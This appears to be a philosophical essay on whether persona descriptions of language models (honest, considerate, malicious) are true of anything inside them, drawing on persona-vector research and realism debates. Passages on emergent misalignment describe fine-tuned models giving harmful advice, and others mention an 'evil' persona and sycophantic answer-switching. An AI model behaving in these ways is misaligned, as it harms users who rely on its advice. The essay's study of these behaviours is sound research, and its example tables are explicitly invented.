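# Selective and structural realism about language model personas after failed predictions

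## Persona descriptions and the argument from their failures

Selective realism and structural realism are positions in the philosophy of science about how much of a successful theory to believe. A selective realist believes only the parts of a theory that were necessary for its successful predictions. A structural realist believes only the theory's claims about relations between things, and suspends judgement on what the things themselves are like. Both positions grew out of the history of physics and chemistry, where theories that had predicted impressively well later turned out to be false. A similar problem now arises for large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. People commonly predict what such a model will do by describing it as a character with traits, values and aims. A recurring character of this kind is called a persona, and a description of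 it in ordinary psychological words is a persona description. Some predictions drawn from persona descriptions have come true and others have failed, so it is an open question how much of a description to believe.

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, explain why the practice might work at all. During pre-training, a model learns to predict how documents continue. The documents contain many real and invented people, so good prediction requires some model of how different characters speak and act. In post-training, developers train the model further on dialogues between a user and an "Assistant". On this account, post-training refines one of the many characters the model can already simulate, and that character's traits largely determine how the finished product behaves. Marks and colleagues do not know how complete the account is.

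Suppose that someone describes a model as honest and considerate, and a user asks it what to do with a neighbour's lost wallet full of cash. We would predict that the model will tell the user to return the wallet with the money inside, because an honest and considerate person would say that. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues, 2026) uses the same question to illustrate an "evil" persona, which advises keeping the cash and returning the empty wallet. Predicting either answer requires no knowledge of the model's code or training data. The main attraction of persona descriptions is that they cover so many cases in so few words. "Honest" and "considerate" also let us predict what the model will say about a misdirected payslip, a friend's bad haircut and many questions that nobody has asked yet.

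The word "persona" has no precise definition in this research. Moskvoretskii and colleagues note that papers use it interchangeably with "trait", "role" and "character". Their working definition of a persona is a behavioural disposition, which the researcher specifies with a plain-language description and a rubric for scoring how strongly a response exhibits it. This is enough to make predictions testable, but it leaves open what, if anything, the description is true of.

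### Realism and instrumentalism

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Realism and Antirealism* defines scientific realism, roughly, as the view that well-confirmed theories are approximately true, that the entities they postulate exist, and that we have good reason to believe their main tenets. An instrumentalist regards a theory as a useful tool and makes no claim about what lies behind the phenomena. Galileo held that the planets really orbit the sun, whereas Cardinal Bellarmine was willing to treat the same theory as a tool for getting the appearances right.

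Realism about personas is the claim that a persona description is at least roughly true of something in the model. For the description "considerate", a stable internal state that produces considerate answers in many different settings might be enough. Realism does not require consciousness or a person inside the model. An instrumentalist uses "considerate" as a convenient word for sorting outputs, and holds that it need not correspond to anything in the model.

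Some philosophers doubt that the line is so sharp. Keeling and Street (2026), in *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations*, use Daniel Dennett's idea of a "real pattern". On Dennett's view, a character has beliefs and desires if attributing them to it allows efficient, accurate and robust prediction of a conversation, and a description in terms of the underlying computation would be intractable. Keeling and Street locate the character in the exchange between user and model, not inside the model. They present their case as plausible but dependent on Dennett's view, which they do not try to establish.

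They add that usefulness counts only where no better psychological account is available. For example, two friends play Dungeons and Dragons, one as a ruthless queen and the other as a bard. The queen's desires predict the game quite well, but an account that mentions only the two players is simpler and more robust, so the queen does not have a mind of her own.

When a prediction based on a persona description fails, an ordinary realist can say that the description was true and the prediction went wrong for some other reason. A follower of Dennett can say this less easily, because on Dennett's view a persona is less real to the extent that it no longer supports robust prediction.

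### Activations and persona directions

The most closely studied candidate for the "something in the model" is a direction in the model's internal activations. Explaining the idea takes only a little arithmetic.

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a long list of numbers. The list passes through a stack of layers. Each layer uses the list and those of earlier tokens to compute an adjustment, which it adds to the list. Researchers call this running total the residual stream. The list of numbers at a given layer and token is an activation. Qwen 2.5-7B, a small open model, has 28 layers, and an activation in a model of that size contains several thousand numbers. These numbers can be treated as the coordinates of a point in a space with one dimension for each number. A direction in this space is a fixed pattern of increases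 and decreases across the numbers.

To find the direction that goes with a trait, researchers compare averages. Moskvoretskii and colleagues, who adapt an earlier method by Chen and colleagues, write one prompt that elicits the trait and another that suppresses it, and they collect the model's responses under both. Twenty questions in five phrasings give a hundred responses per persona. A second model scores each response from 0 to 100, once for the trait and once for coherence, and the researchers discard whatever falls below the threshold. For each remaining response they average the activations over its tokens at one chosen layer. The persona direction is then

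v = m₊ − m₋

where m₊ is the average over the responses that show the trait and m₋ the average over those that do not. *Persona Vectors in Games* (2026) computes a direction for altruism in Qwen 2.5-7B in nearly the same way. There the responses come in pairs, a pair enters the calculation only if the altruistic response scores at least 50 and its counterpart less than 50, and the average runs over the differences within pairs. Where every response has a partner the two calculations give the same result. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, apply the idea to a whole character: they take the average for a model's default assistant and subtract the average for a wide range of other roles, from a list of 275 that includes a jester, an oracle and a hive. The result is the Assistant Axis of their title.

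This example uses two dimensions instead of thousands to keep the arithmetic simple. Suppose two considerate responses have the activations (3, 6) and (5, 4), and two inconsiderate ones have (0, 2) and (2, 0). The averages are (4, 5) and (1, 1), and the direction is the difference between them, v = (3, 4). Dividing v by its length, 5, gives the unit direction (0.6, 0.8). A new response with the activation (2, 1) lies 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2 units along this direction. The considerate average lies 6.4 units along it and the inconsiderate average 1.4, so by this measure the new response is closer to the inconsiderate ones.

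Steering means adding a multiple of a direction to the model's activations while it runs, to change its behaviour. In the example, adding v once moves (2, 1) to (5, 5), which lies 7 units along the direction. Moskvoretskii and colleagues set the size of the addition as a fraction of the typical length of an activation at that layer, so that settings are comparable across versions of a model. Ablation means removing the part of the activations that lies along a direction, to see what behaviour is lost with it. In the example, subtracting 2 × (0.6, 0.8) from (2, 1) gives (0.8, −0.6), which lies 0 units along the direction. The part at right angles to the direction is unchanged.

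The formula produces a direction from any two sets of responses whose averages differ, including sets sorted by length or by number of commas. Computing a direction for considerateness is therefore no evidence that the model contains any such thing. Evidence has to come from the results when researchers measure new responses against the direction, steer the model with it, or ablate it. The method also relies on the persona description from the outset, because the prompts and the scoring rubric both use the words whose standing is in dispute.

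### The argument from success, and Laudan's reply

The usual argument for realism starts from successful prediction. Hilary Putnam held that realism is the only philosophy that "doesn't make the success of science a miracle", a line Laudan (1981) quotes at the start of his attack on realism, *A Confutation of Convergent Realism*. Laudan spells out the argument as an inference to the best explanation: if theories are approximately true, they will typically succeed; if their central terms refer to real things, they will generally succeed; theories do succeed; so they are probably approximately true and their terms probably refer.

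The argument is easy to extend to personas. Someone who thinks of a model as honest and considerate correctly predicts what it will output about wallets, payslips and haircuts. This would be remarkable luck if nothing in the model corresponded to that description, so something probably does. But a model that merely reproduced common advice would also recommend returning a lost wallet, because nearly everyone who writes about lost wallets recommends it. Correct predictions on familiar questions therefore support realism only weakly, and would support it much more strongly on unfamiliar questions where the description and common advice imply different answers.

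Laudan's objection is that many past theories succeeded although their central terms referred to nothing. He counts a theory as successful if it has worked in a variety of explanatory contexts, has led to confirmed predictions and has had broad explanatory scope. His best case is the optical ether, the medium in which light waves were supposed to travel. Augustin Fresnel's theory of light relied on the ether, which does not exist, but it implied that a bright spot should appear at the centre of the shadow of a circular disc. Experiment then confirmed this surprising prediction. Laudan's list also includes the phlogiston theory of combustion and the caloric theory, which treated heat as a fluid. He guesses that for every highly successful past theory whose terms we still think refer, one could find half a dozen whose terms do not.

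Philosophers call the argument from this record the pessimistic induction, and they read it in two ways. On the bolder reading, most successful theories have been false, so our present ones are probably false too. Saatsi (2005), in *On the Pessimistic Induction and Two Fallacies*, prefers a more modest reading, on which Laudan attacks only the step from success to truth. For persona descriptions the modest reading comes out roughly as follows:

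1. Assume that predictive success is a reliable sign that a persona description is true of a model.
2. Some persona descriptions predicted a model's behaviour well over a range of situations.
3. Those same descriptions later failed, in ways that show them to have been false.
4. So predictive success is not a reliable sign of truth, and the present success of a description does not show that the persona is real.

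This version of the argument is easier to make than Laudan's in one respect. A historian has to rely on present physics to call the ether theory false, but the model's own behaviour can show that a persona description is false even without a successor theory.

Step 3 is harder to establish than it looks. A trait description can be true despite exceptions, as when a considerate person is thoughtless once. The model may also have changed since it was described. For example, fine-tuning a model (training it further) on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code, can make it behave harmfully in many other contexts, which is called emergent misalignment. Someone who called the model harmless before the fine-tuning may have been right at the time, even though their predictions fail afterwards. Such a failure is evidence against the description only if the description was supposed to hold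 through that kind of change.

Step 2 also requires a description to have fitted answers other than the ones it was based on. If it never did, it lacked the kind of success that realists appeal to, and its later failure does not weaken the argument from success.

### How far the induction reaches

Peter Lewis argued in 2001 that the induction commits a statistical fallacy. Success can be a reliable test of truth even when most successful theories are false, provided that true theories are rare. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Realism and Theory Change in Science* illustrates this with an example in which 1 theory in 50 is true, every true theory succeeds, and 5% of false theories also succeed. Out of 1,000 theories, 20 are true, and 49 of the 980 false ones succeed. The probability that a successful theory is true is then 20/69, or about 0.29. Successful false theories outnumber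 successful true ones by more than two to one, as Laudan's record would lead one to expect, but success still raises the probability of truth from 0.02 to 0.29.

So a list of persona descriptions that worked for a while and then failed does not by itself show that success is worthless as evidence. But at 0.29, a successful description is still more likely false than true, and that figure depends heavily on the assumption that only 5% of false descriptions succeed. Many more will succeed if vague descriptions fit almost any polite model, or if common advice produces the same outputs. If half of them succeed, there are 490 false successes and 20 true ones, and the probability drops to about 0.04. The realist therefore needs tests that false descriptions usually fail, because more successes on easy tests would add little support.

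Saatsi rejects Lewis's reply, arguing that nobody can say which theories belong to the pool of false and unsuccessful ones. The pool might include every proposal in every journal, or only those by eminent scientists. Without a definite pool, the rate of 5% has no meaning. The difficulty is perhaps less severe for personas, since a researcher can fix a list of trait words in advance and test a model against each. Lu and colleagues worked with a list of 240 traits, though for another purpose. Any rate obtained this way would hold only for the list and tests used.

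Moti Mizrahi objects that Laudan's list of theories is not a random sample, since all of them predate the twentieth century and Laudan picked them for their past success. Mizrahi collected 124 theories from various sources, drew 40 at random and found 72% accepted, 15% abandoned and 12% still in debate. (Acceptance does not establish truth, and recent theories have had little time to fail.) The record for personas contains far fewer failures than Laudan's list. All of them are recent and come from a small number of model families, and researchers often went looking for them or published them because they were surprising. Such a collection cannot give a general failure rate. The recorded successes are no more representative, so they cannot give a general success rate either.

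The failures may also be concentrated in one kind of persona description. Saatsi retells an example of Marc Lange's in which a company's board of ten has changed 240 times in ten years. A new member might conclude that most of the board will soon be gone, but nine members may have stayed throughout while one seat changed hands 240 times. Similarly, many failed persona predictions could stem from descriptions based on a model's answers to questionnaires about itself, while other kinds of description hold up. Saatsi replies that the example does not undermine the modest reading of Laudan, because that reading makes no prediction about which theories will fail. But the example is still a reason not to infer from a handful of failures that persona descriptions in general are false.

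### What a realist can do about the failures

A realist who takes the failures seriously can try to keep the whole description by attributing the failed prediction to a misjudged situation or to the model having switched to a different persona. This response has some support. Lu and colleagues report that models do drift from their default character, especially in conversations with emotionally vulnerable users or in ones that press the model to reflect on its own processes, and they detect the drift in the activations. Without such independent evidence, the response is too easy to make, because if every failure counts as the appearance of another persona, the description excludes nothing and its successes are no longer evidence for it.

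The opposite course is to return to instrumentalism and keep using the persona description as a tool without treating any of it as true of the model. This is safe and may be enough for many practical purposes, but it doesn't explain why the description's predictions succeeded when they did, or help predict where it will fail next.

The remaining option is to keep only part of the theory. Henri Poincaré did this in 1900 when he pointed out that Fresnel's equations for reflected light survive in James Clerk Maxwell's theory of electromagnetism, although the mechanical picture Fresnel derived them from does not. For a language model, the part worth keeping might be a few persona directions, while the character with values and aims is abandoned, as the ether was. Laudan anticipated this kind of retreat and thought it would force realists to give up their claim that evidence for a theory supports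 everything the theory asserts, including its deepest claims. If tests support only parts of a theory, then even a highly successful theory may have central terms that refer to nothing. The central terms of a persona description are words like "honest" and "considerate", and a realist who keeps only a direction still has to show that it has anything to do with honesty.

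## Philosophical argument: keeping only what the successful predictions needed

If evidence supports only part of what a theory asserts, a realist needs a way to tell which part. Philip Kitcher and Stathis Psillos each developed such a method in the 1990s, and philosophers use Psillos's name for it, *divide et impera*, or divide and conquer. Both concede to Laudan that a theory can predict well and still be false as a whole, but they hold that the parts responsible for the successful predictions were roughly true and that later theories kept them.

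According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Kitcher distinguishes working posits, which contribute to a theory's explanations, from presuppositional posits, which are entities that apparently have to exist for those explanations to be true. The ether looks like a presuppositional posit, because Fresnel calculated with waves and it seemed obvious that waves need something to travel through. The character in a persona description may also be a presuppositional posit. If a model's answers are malicious, it seems that the malice must belong to someone, but perhaps no prediction depends on that.

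Psillos distinguishes the claims that contributed to a theory's success from idle ones, and one of his main cases is caloric, the supposed fluid of heat. Pierre-Simon Laplace used it to predict the speed of sound. A sound wave compresses air so quickly that no heat flows in or out, and the compressed air warms up. Laplace supposed that compression released caloric hidden in the air. Psillos points out that the calculation works equally well if compression releases hidden heat, whatever heat may be. The prediction didn't depend on heat being a fluid, so its success wasn't evidence that the fluid existed.

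Alai (2021), in *The Historical Challenge to Realism and Essential Deployment*, gives the same treatment to another success of the caloric theory, the prediction that all gases expand at the same rate. He lists six claims about caloric that went into the prediction and rewrites each without caloric. For example, "more caloric means a higher temperature" becomes the same claim about heat. At least one rewriting is less convincing. Caloric theorists attributed the elasticity of gases to repulsion between caloric particles. Alai attributes it to repulsive forces that heat involves, and regards this as true as far as we know. But modern physics explains the pressure of a gas mainly by the motion of its particles, which need not repel each other at all, so removing caloric from a claim does not ensure that what remains is true.

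### Psillos's test and its repair

Suppose a prediction P follows from a hypothesis H together with other hypotheses and auxiliary assumptions. On Psillos's test, H was indispensable if P does not follow from the other hypotheses and assumptions alone, and no other available hypothesis could replace H. A replacement counts only if it is consistent with those other hypotheses and assumptions, does not have P written into it, and could explain something.

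Lyons (2009), in *Criteria for Attributing Predictive Responsibility in the Scientific Realism Debate*, argues that Psillos leaves too much open for anyone to apply the condition about replacements. Psillos does not say whether a replacement must be available when the scientist makes the prediction or later, or whether it may lose other experimentally confirmed predictions. Lyons also thinks that whether someone could have replaced H has no bearing on whether H contributed to the prediction. Finally, he complains that Psillos never applies the test in his own case studies. For the ether, Psillos shows that later physicists dropped the mechanical models and concludes directly from this that the models had not been needed.

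Lyons would rather give credit to whatever scientists actually used. This is simpler, but it makes realism harder to defend, because scientists have used many false hypotheses to make successful predictions. Johannes Kepler, for example, assumed that a moving soul turns the Sun and that the Sun's rays push the planets around, and he used these assumptions to predict that the Sun spins.

Alai replies that we should believe only the weakest hypothesis that would explain the success. He replaces the disputed condition with one taken largely from Peter Vickers. Under this condition, a successful prediction gives us no reason to believe H if H contributed only by entailing a weaker claim, H\*, that would have been enough with the same other assumptions. Alai asks us to imagine that Newton had put a demi-god inside every massive body, with each demi-god attracting the others by a force F = Gm₁m₂/r².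 This theory predicts the same orbits as Newton's own. The orbits are no evidence for demi-gods, because the force law, which the theory entails, is enough to predict them.

The repair deals with most of Lyons's complaints. Since H\* is part of H, there is no separate question of when it became available, and it cannot conflict with any assumption that was consistent with H. H\* may also fail to yield some other prediction that H yields. H is then unnecessary for the first prediction but may be necessary for the other, so whether H is necessary always depends on which prediction is being considered.

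Every hypothesis H entails weaker claims such as "H or the Moon is made of cheese", and with enough ingenuity one could find a claim of this kind to replace any hypothesis. To rule this out, Alai requires H\* to keep to H's subject matter, in a sense he takes from Stephen Yablo. For example, "It's spring" is part of "It's April". "It's April" also entails "It's April or the streets are wet", but that claim is not part of it, because wet streets would make it true and they are a different subject.

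The repaired test works better for withdrawing belief than for granting it. We can show that H was unnecessary by finding a weaker claim, H\*, that would have been enough for the prediction. Showing that H was necessary would require knowing that no weaker claim could ever be enough, and Alai accepts that we are never certain of this.

### The insecure-code prediction

We can try this on a persona prediction about emergent misalignment. Suppose a developer fine-tunes a model on code with security holes. A forecaster starts from the hypothesis (H) that the model has become a malicious character, and predicts (P) that it will give harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming more often than before.

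With some ordinary assumptions, H yields P. Malicious characters do harm on all sorts of subjects, and we can assume that this one will appear in conversations about health or money as well as in code. Without H, the forecaster knows only that fine-tuning makes a model produce more text like its training examples. The forecaster can then predict that the model will write more insecure code, but can predict nothing about health or money. So H is not idle in the simple sense that we could derive P without it.

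Now let H\* be the claim that training moved the model along a direction that makes harmful answers more likely in many contexts. If health and money are among those contexts, P follows. H\* does not mention malice, intentions or a character, so the prediction seems to have needed the direction but not the character.

This is too quick, because H does not entail H\*. H\* contains two claims. The first, about behaviour, is that training raised the rate of harmful answers in many contexts. H entails this, or very nearly, since a character that rarely did any harm would hardly count as malicious. The second, about the mechanism, is that a shift along a direction in the activations produced the rise. Malice does not imply this, and someone can firmly believe in the malicious character without ever having heard of activations. Laplace's case was different, because his claim about caloric already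 contained the claim about hidden heat.

If we apply the test strictly, only the behavioural claim can replace H. That claim is enough for P, so P supports neither the malicious character nor the direction. This is awkward for a selective realist, because an instrumentalist can also accept a generalisation about outputs.

The weakening might not stop even there. The weakest claim that yields P is P itself, and accepting P doesn't require realism. Alai answers that P is usually not part of H, because H yields P only with the help of other assumptions. This answer partly works here. The behavioural claim goes beyond P, since it also covers subjects on which nobody has questioned the model, but it still doesn't describe the model's interior. Vickers has noticed a related danger, that the weakening might continue until only mathematical structure is left, which would turn selective realism into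 structural realism. But in *Quo Vadis Selective Scientific Realism?*, Vickers (2018) considers the selective realist well placed against the historical challenges and dismisses the fear that qualifications will destroy the position.

Other predictions could still give us reason to believe in the direction. If H\* is true, the model's activations should have shifted along the direction even on questions it then answers harmlessly, and removing the shift should reduce harmful answers on health, money and other subjects together. Neither prediction follows from the behavioural claim or from the idea of a malicious character. Ian Hacking thought that successful manipulation, such as removing the shift, was the best reason to believe in something unobservable.

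The character, too, may be necessary for predictions other than P. "Many contexts" doesn't specify which unrelated answers will change, so they could be about a headache, a dull afternoon or the capital of Australia. A forecaster who believes the model has become a malicious character can be more specific, and will expect harm mainly where there is someone to hurt, perhaps with reassurance to hide the danger. A second forecaster, who believes the model has become a careless character, would also predict P, because careless people write insecure code and give dangerous advice too. But this forecaster would expect wrong capitals as often as wrong doses, and no attempt to hide anything.

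"Malicious" and "careless" contradict each other about intention. Alai holds that when two incompatible hypotheses both yield a prediction, the points on which they differ contributed nothing to it. P therefore cannot support "malicious" over "careless", and the useful questions are the ones on which the two forecasters disagree.

Dean Peters has objected that the Vickers-Alai test cannot account for the way theories unify what they explain. The objection is serious for persona descriptions, whose main attraction is their breadth. If we test one prediction at a time, each needs only a narrow tendency, such as giving bad advice about headaches. But the forecaster got the predictions about headaches, loans and dull afternoons from a single word, before seeing any of the answers. To test the description fairly, we have to take a batch of predictions fixed in advance and check whether anything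 weaker than the description would have produced them all.

### Comparing three forecasts

We can turn this into an experiment. A researcher takes the fine-tuned model and a set of held-out questions, which played no part in the fine-tuning or in computing the direction. Before the model answers, she makes three kinds of forecast of whether each answer will be harmful:

- (a) from the training data and the question alone
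- (b) from the model's position along the direction, which she measures at the last token of the question, so that the answer cannot influence the measurement
- (c) from the full description, by asking judges whether a malicious character would answer this question harmfully

All the numbers in this example are invented. The model is asked 400 questions, all requests for everyday advice, and answers 100 of them harmfully. A forecast based on the training data and the type of question puts the chance of a harmful answer at 25% for every question. The model is high along the direction on half the questions and low on the other half. The judges expect harmful answers to half the questions. The table shows the number of harmful answers out of the questions asked, for two possible outcomes of the experiment.

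| Position | Judges expect harm? | Description adds something | Description adds nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Yes | 70 of 100 | 64 of 160 |
| High | No | 10 of 100 | 16 of 40 |
| Low | Yes | 20 of 100 | 4 of 40 |
| Low | No | 0 of 100 | 16 of 160 |

A forecast's error is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the actual result (1 for a harmful answer, 0 for a harmless one), averaged over the questions. Lower is better. If the forecast for a group of questions equals the true rate r, the group's average error is r(1 − r). Forecasting 25% for everything gives 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.1875. In both outcomes, 40% of the answers are harmful at high positions and 10% at low ones, so adding the position reduces the error to (0.24 + 0.09)/2 = 0.165. The other entries are calculated the same way.

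| Forecast from | Description adds something | Description adds nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Training data and question | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| These and position | 0.165 | 0.165 |
| These and description | 0.148 | 0.179 |
| All of them | 0.115 | 0.165 |

In the last column, the description still improves on the training data and question, from 0.188 to 0.179. The judges did better than chance only because their expectations roughly followed the position. Whatever they expect, the model answers harmfully 40% of the time at high positions and 10% of the time at low ones. A researcher who never measured the position would count the improvement as a success for the malicious character. This is the statistical counterpart of a hypothesis that works only through something weaker. In the other outcome, the researcher learns something from the description that the position does not provide. Among the high-position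 questions, the model answers harmfully 70% of the time when the judges expect harm and 10% of the time when they do not.

In a real experiment, the researcher should set the percentages on one batch of questions and score them on another. She also needs a strong version of (a), because the judges in (c) have no information beyond the training data and the question, and the description only gives them a way to use it. A statistical model trained on many other questions and answers, with no trait words in its input, would be suitable. She should also repeat (c) with "careless" in place of "malicious". If the judges do equally well, their success is due to what the two descriptions share. Finally, the favourable outcome would show only that this particular direction is no substitute for the description, since a description that outperforms one direction may not outperform four.

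### Hindsight

The philosopher Kyle Stanford objects that realists choose the surviving parts of a theory with hindsight. They use present science to decide both which parts of an old theory were true and which parts produced its success. The two sets of parts are then bound to match, so the match is no evidence for realism.

Psillos replies that the two questions are separate, because a theory's success does not depend on what replaced it. Albert Einstein accepted that Newton's theory accounted for 531 arcseconds per century of the slow turning of Mercury's orbit. He could see, without relying on his own theory, that Newton's law of attraction was responsible, so he wanted general relativity to yield it as a limiting case. Lyons criticizes Psillos's test but defends it against Stanford. If "available" means available when the scientist made the prediction, we can apply the test without assuming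 that any present theory is true.

Alai takes a position in between. Fresnel and Maxwell derived predictions from the claim that the ether vibrates, although "there is a vibrating medium" would have been enough. They could have noticed this, but they assumed that every medium is material, so they thought neither claim could be true without the other. We can tell the claims apart because we have since given up that assumption. We do this in hindsight, but it isn't circular, because it doesn't assume that whatever survived must be true.

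Stanford's objection is harder to answer for persona directions. Anyone could see that the calculation of Mercury's orbit used Newton's law. But the forecaster who expected harm from a malicious character did not use a direction in their reasoning, so a direction cannot be one of the parts of the description that produced the prediction. At best, it explains afterwards why the description worked.

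The usual way of finding a direction also favours agreement with the description, because the prompts and scoring rubric already use the trait words. A direction found this way will probably agree with the description on similar questions, whether or not it played any part in the earlier successes. The description has the same role here as present science has in Stanford's objection.

So I think Psillos's reply fails for directions that researchers select after the successes they are supposed to explain. But unlike historians, researchers can run a new test by fine-tuning another model. If they fix the direction, the layer and the forecasting rule first, then train on a different narrow set of bad examples and predict the results, hindsight cannot affect their choices. They could also find a direction without using trait words, by running the same neutral texts through a model before and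 after fine-tuning and subtracting the average activations. If that direction predicted successfully, the word "malicious" would not explain the success, though researchers would need separate evidence to link the direction to malice.

### Working posits that contradict each other

Florian Boge, a critic listed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, argues instead that the posits that produce success may contradict one another. His main case is the atomic nucleus. The liquid-drop model assumes that protons and neutrons interact strongly and can hardly move without colliding, and it predicts how a nucleus oscillates as a whole. The shell model assumes that they move almost freely, and it predicts the numbers of protons or neutrons at which nuclei are exceptionally stable. Neither model can make its predictions using the other's assumption. Boge concludes that when k incompatible families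 of theories all succeed, we should give no theory more than a 1/k probability of being even approximately true, unless we have another reason to favour it.

Alai maintains that science has never had two incompatible hypotheses that were both essential to the same risky prediction, and he invites critics to find a pair. The nuclear models are not a counterexample, because they are essential to different predictions. But they are still a problem for selective realists, who are supposed to believe whatever any success required and so would have to believe both that nucleons collide constantly and that they rarely collide.

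Boge's other case comes from psychometrics, the theory of psychological measurement, and is closer to persona descriptions. In the model of the Danish statistician Georg Rasch, the probability that a person answers a test item correctly is

e^(β − δ) / (1 + e^(β − δ))

where β is the person's ability and δ the item's difficulty. Item response theory, a rival approach, allows further parameters. Its two-parameter model multiplies β − δ by a number α that measures how sharply the item separates able people from less able ones.

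In Rasch's model, items have the same order of difficulty for everyone, whereas in the other model the order can depend on who is answering. As an invented example of the latter, suppose one item has α = 1 and δ = 0, and another has α = 2 and δ = 0.5. A person with β = 0 answers the first item correctly 50% of the time and the second 27% of the time. For a person with β = 2, the figures are 88% and 95%, so the second item is now the easier one. Rasch held that if the comparison between two items depends on who is answering, the items do not measure the same ability.

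Both approaches have had successes. When the results of a Danish military intelligence test did not fit his model, Rasch kept the model, examined the test and found that it mixed different kinds of item. The military designed new tests, which did not fit either, and Rasch traced the misfit to time limits. Once he allowed for unanswered items, the fit was good. Adding a parameter to the model might have fitted the data at once and hidden both faults. Boge concedes that this case is weaker than the nuclear one, because "something is wrong with the test" is not a very specific prediction. The dispute is also partly about what should count as measurement, and a rule about that cannot be false in the way a claim about nucleons can.

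Both models can easily be applied to a fine-tuned language model. β can stand for how far training has pushed the language model towards harmful answers, and δ for how much of a push a question needs before its answer turns harmful. The δ values then specify which unrelated answers change first, which H\* left out. Both models imply that a larger push makes every answer more likely to be harmful (as long as α is positive), so researchers cannot tell them apart by testing forecasts that rely only on this. They could instead steer a language model by increasing amounts and see whether the questions keep their order. If the order changes, a single score for maliciousness may still predict the average rate of harm, but it does not measure one trait in Rasch's sense.

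Even a good fit would not settle whether the trait exists. Peterson's *Methodological empiricism* describes a dispute about this among theorists of human testing. Borsboom and colleagues argued in 2003 that choosing a model in which a trait causes the answers commits a researcher to the trait's existence, but Hood (2013) thought the choice required only a "minimal epistemic realism", a weaker position to which realists had retreated partly because successful theories had proved false. The Vickers-Alai test favours Hood, because forecasts from a trait score need only the pattern among the answers, not the further claim that a trait causes it.

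Boge's difficulty could also arise for whole persona descriptions. "Malicious" might be necessary for predicting some of a fine-tuned model's answers and "careless" for predicting others, although the same character cannot do harm both on purpose and by accident in the same answer. A realist about personas can reply, as a nuclear physicist cannot, that the model may present a malicious character on some questions and a careless one on others. To support this reply, the realist needs evidence, available before the model answers, of which character will appear, such as the model's position along two separate directions.

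## Behavioural tests: which persona predictions failed and which held

Researchers who test persona descriptions against behaviour usually either take the description from the model's answers to a personality questionnaire (its self-report) or write one themselves and put it in the prompt. They then give the model a different kind of task and check whether it behaves as the description implies.

### Broad traits

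In *The Personality Illusion*, Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) tested twelve models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and some small open models. Each model rated its agreement with statements from the Big Five Inventory, a standard questionnaire that scores people on openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. It also completed a questionnaire about self-regulation, the ability to control impulses and pursue goals. The researchers took each measurement 27 times, using three system prompts (short instructions that precede the conversation), three temperatures (settings that control how randomly the model chooses tokens) and three runs of each combination.

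The self-reports looked quite like human personalities. For six of the models, the researchers also tested the base version, which is pre-trained but not post-trained. The post-trained versions gave steadier answers on five of the six traits, and their traits mostly correlated as they do in people. For example, higher conscientiousness went with higher self-regulation, and higher neuroticism went with lower self-regulation.

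The models then did tasks adapted from psychology experiments:

- In the Columbia Card Task, a test of risk-taking, the model chooses how many of 32 face-down cards to turn over. Good cards earn points, but a bad card costs points and ends the game.
- In the test of implicit bias, the model assigns words such as "peace" and "hostile" to one of two social groups, such as Black and White. The score depends on how unevenly it distributes the pleasant and unpleasant words.
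- In the honesty task, the model answers a factual question and rates its confidence from 0 to 10. It later sees its answer and rates its confidence again. The researchers scored how well the confidence matched the model's accuracy and how well the two ratings agreed.
- In the sycophancy task, the model answers yes or no to a moral dilemma. It then gets the same dilemma from a user who prefers the opposite answer, and the score is how often it switches.

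Han and colleagues took their predictions from findings about people, for example that extraverts take more risks and agreeable people conform more. About 24% of the associations between a trait and a task were statistically significant, and only 52% of those were in the direction found in people, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

Chance alone would normally make only 5% or 10% of the associations significant, so the self-reports may have had some connection with behaviour. But the connection doesn't help someone who reasons about the model as they would about a person. In the large models, more agreeable self-reports went with more switching on the moral dilemmas, as expected, but in the small models they went with less. Qwen3 235B was the one clear exception, with 82% of its associations, significant or not, running in the human direction. GPT-4o reached 68% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet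 64%, neither clearly above chance.

### Specific intentions

Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026), largely the same team, suspected that this test was too hard. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* points out that broad traits predict specific acts poorly even in people, with correlations that rarely exceed 0.20. (A correlation of 1 is a perfect linear relation, 0 is none, and −1 is a perfect inverse one.) The team therefore compared the Big Five with the Theory of Planned Behavior, which the psychologist Icek Ajzen developed to predict particular acts. In this theory, people's intentions depend on their attitude to the act, whether they feel that others expect it of them, and whether they think they can do it. People's intentions correlate with their behaviour at about 0.47.

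The two questionnaires differ mainly in how specific they are. A Big Five item is about being cautious in general, whereas the corresponding Theory of Planned Behavior item is about intending to turn over cards carefully in this game.

Kocielnik and colleagues tested eleven models from 2024 and 2025 on versions of the same four tasks. For each task they described two policies, and the model rated, among other things, its attitude to each policy and its intention to follow it. The policies were avoiding losses and seeking gains in the card task, and judging independently and deferring when uncertain in the sycophancy task. The researchers varied the temperature, system prompt and random seed to get 27 settings, which with two policies gave about 54 observations per model and task. For each model, they calculated the correlation between its ratings of a policy and how well its behaviour fitted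 that policy. No prompt told the model to behave consistently with its ratings.

When the questionnaire and the task were in the same conversation, the Theory of Planned Behavior's average correlation with behaviour was +0.40 over risk-taking, honesty and sycophancy, not far below the human figure. Including implicit bias lowers the average to +0.25, but the theory covers voluntary acts, not automatic associations. The Big Five predicted almost nothing, with an average correlation across models of +0.01, against +0.21 for the Theory of Planned Behavior. Only 3 of the 88 Big Five correlations were significant, when about four would be expected by chance, and only one of the three was in the expected direction.

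The +0.01 is weaker evidence against the Big Five than it looks. Human studies compare people with each other, but this correlation compares different settings of a single model. If a model has a certain level of openness, changing the random seed should not alter it, so most of the variation in its score between settings may be noise. When Kocielnik and colleagues repeated the questionnaire in another conversation with the same settings, the two sets of openness scores correlated at only +0.01, and such noise can't predict anything. They also compared the eleven models with each other. As they had expected, models with higher neuroticism scores turned over fewer cards. Models with higher openness scores unexpectedly showed more bias, but eleven models are too few to confirm either result.

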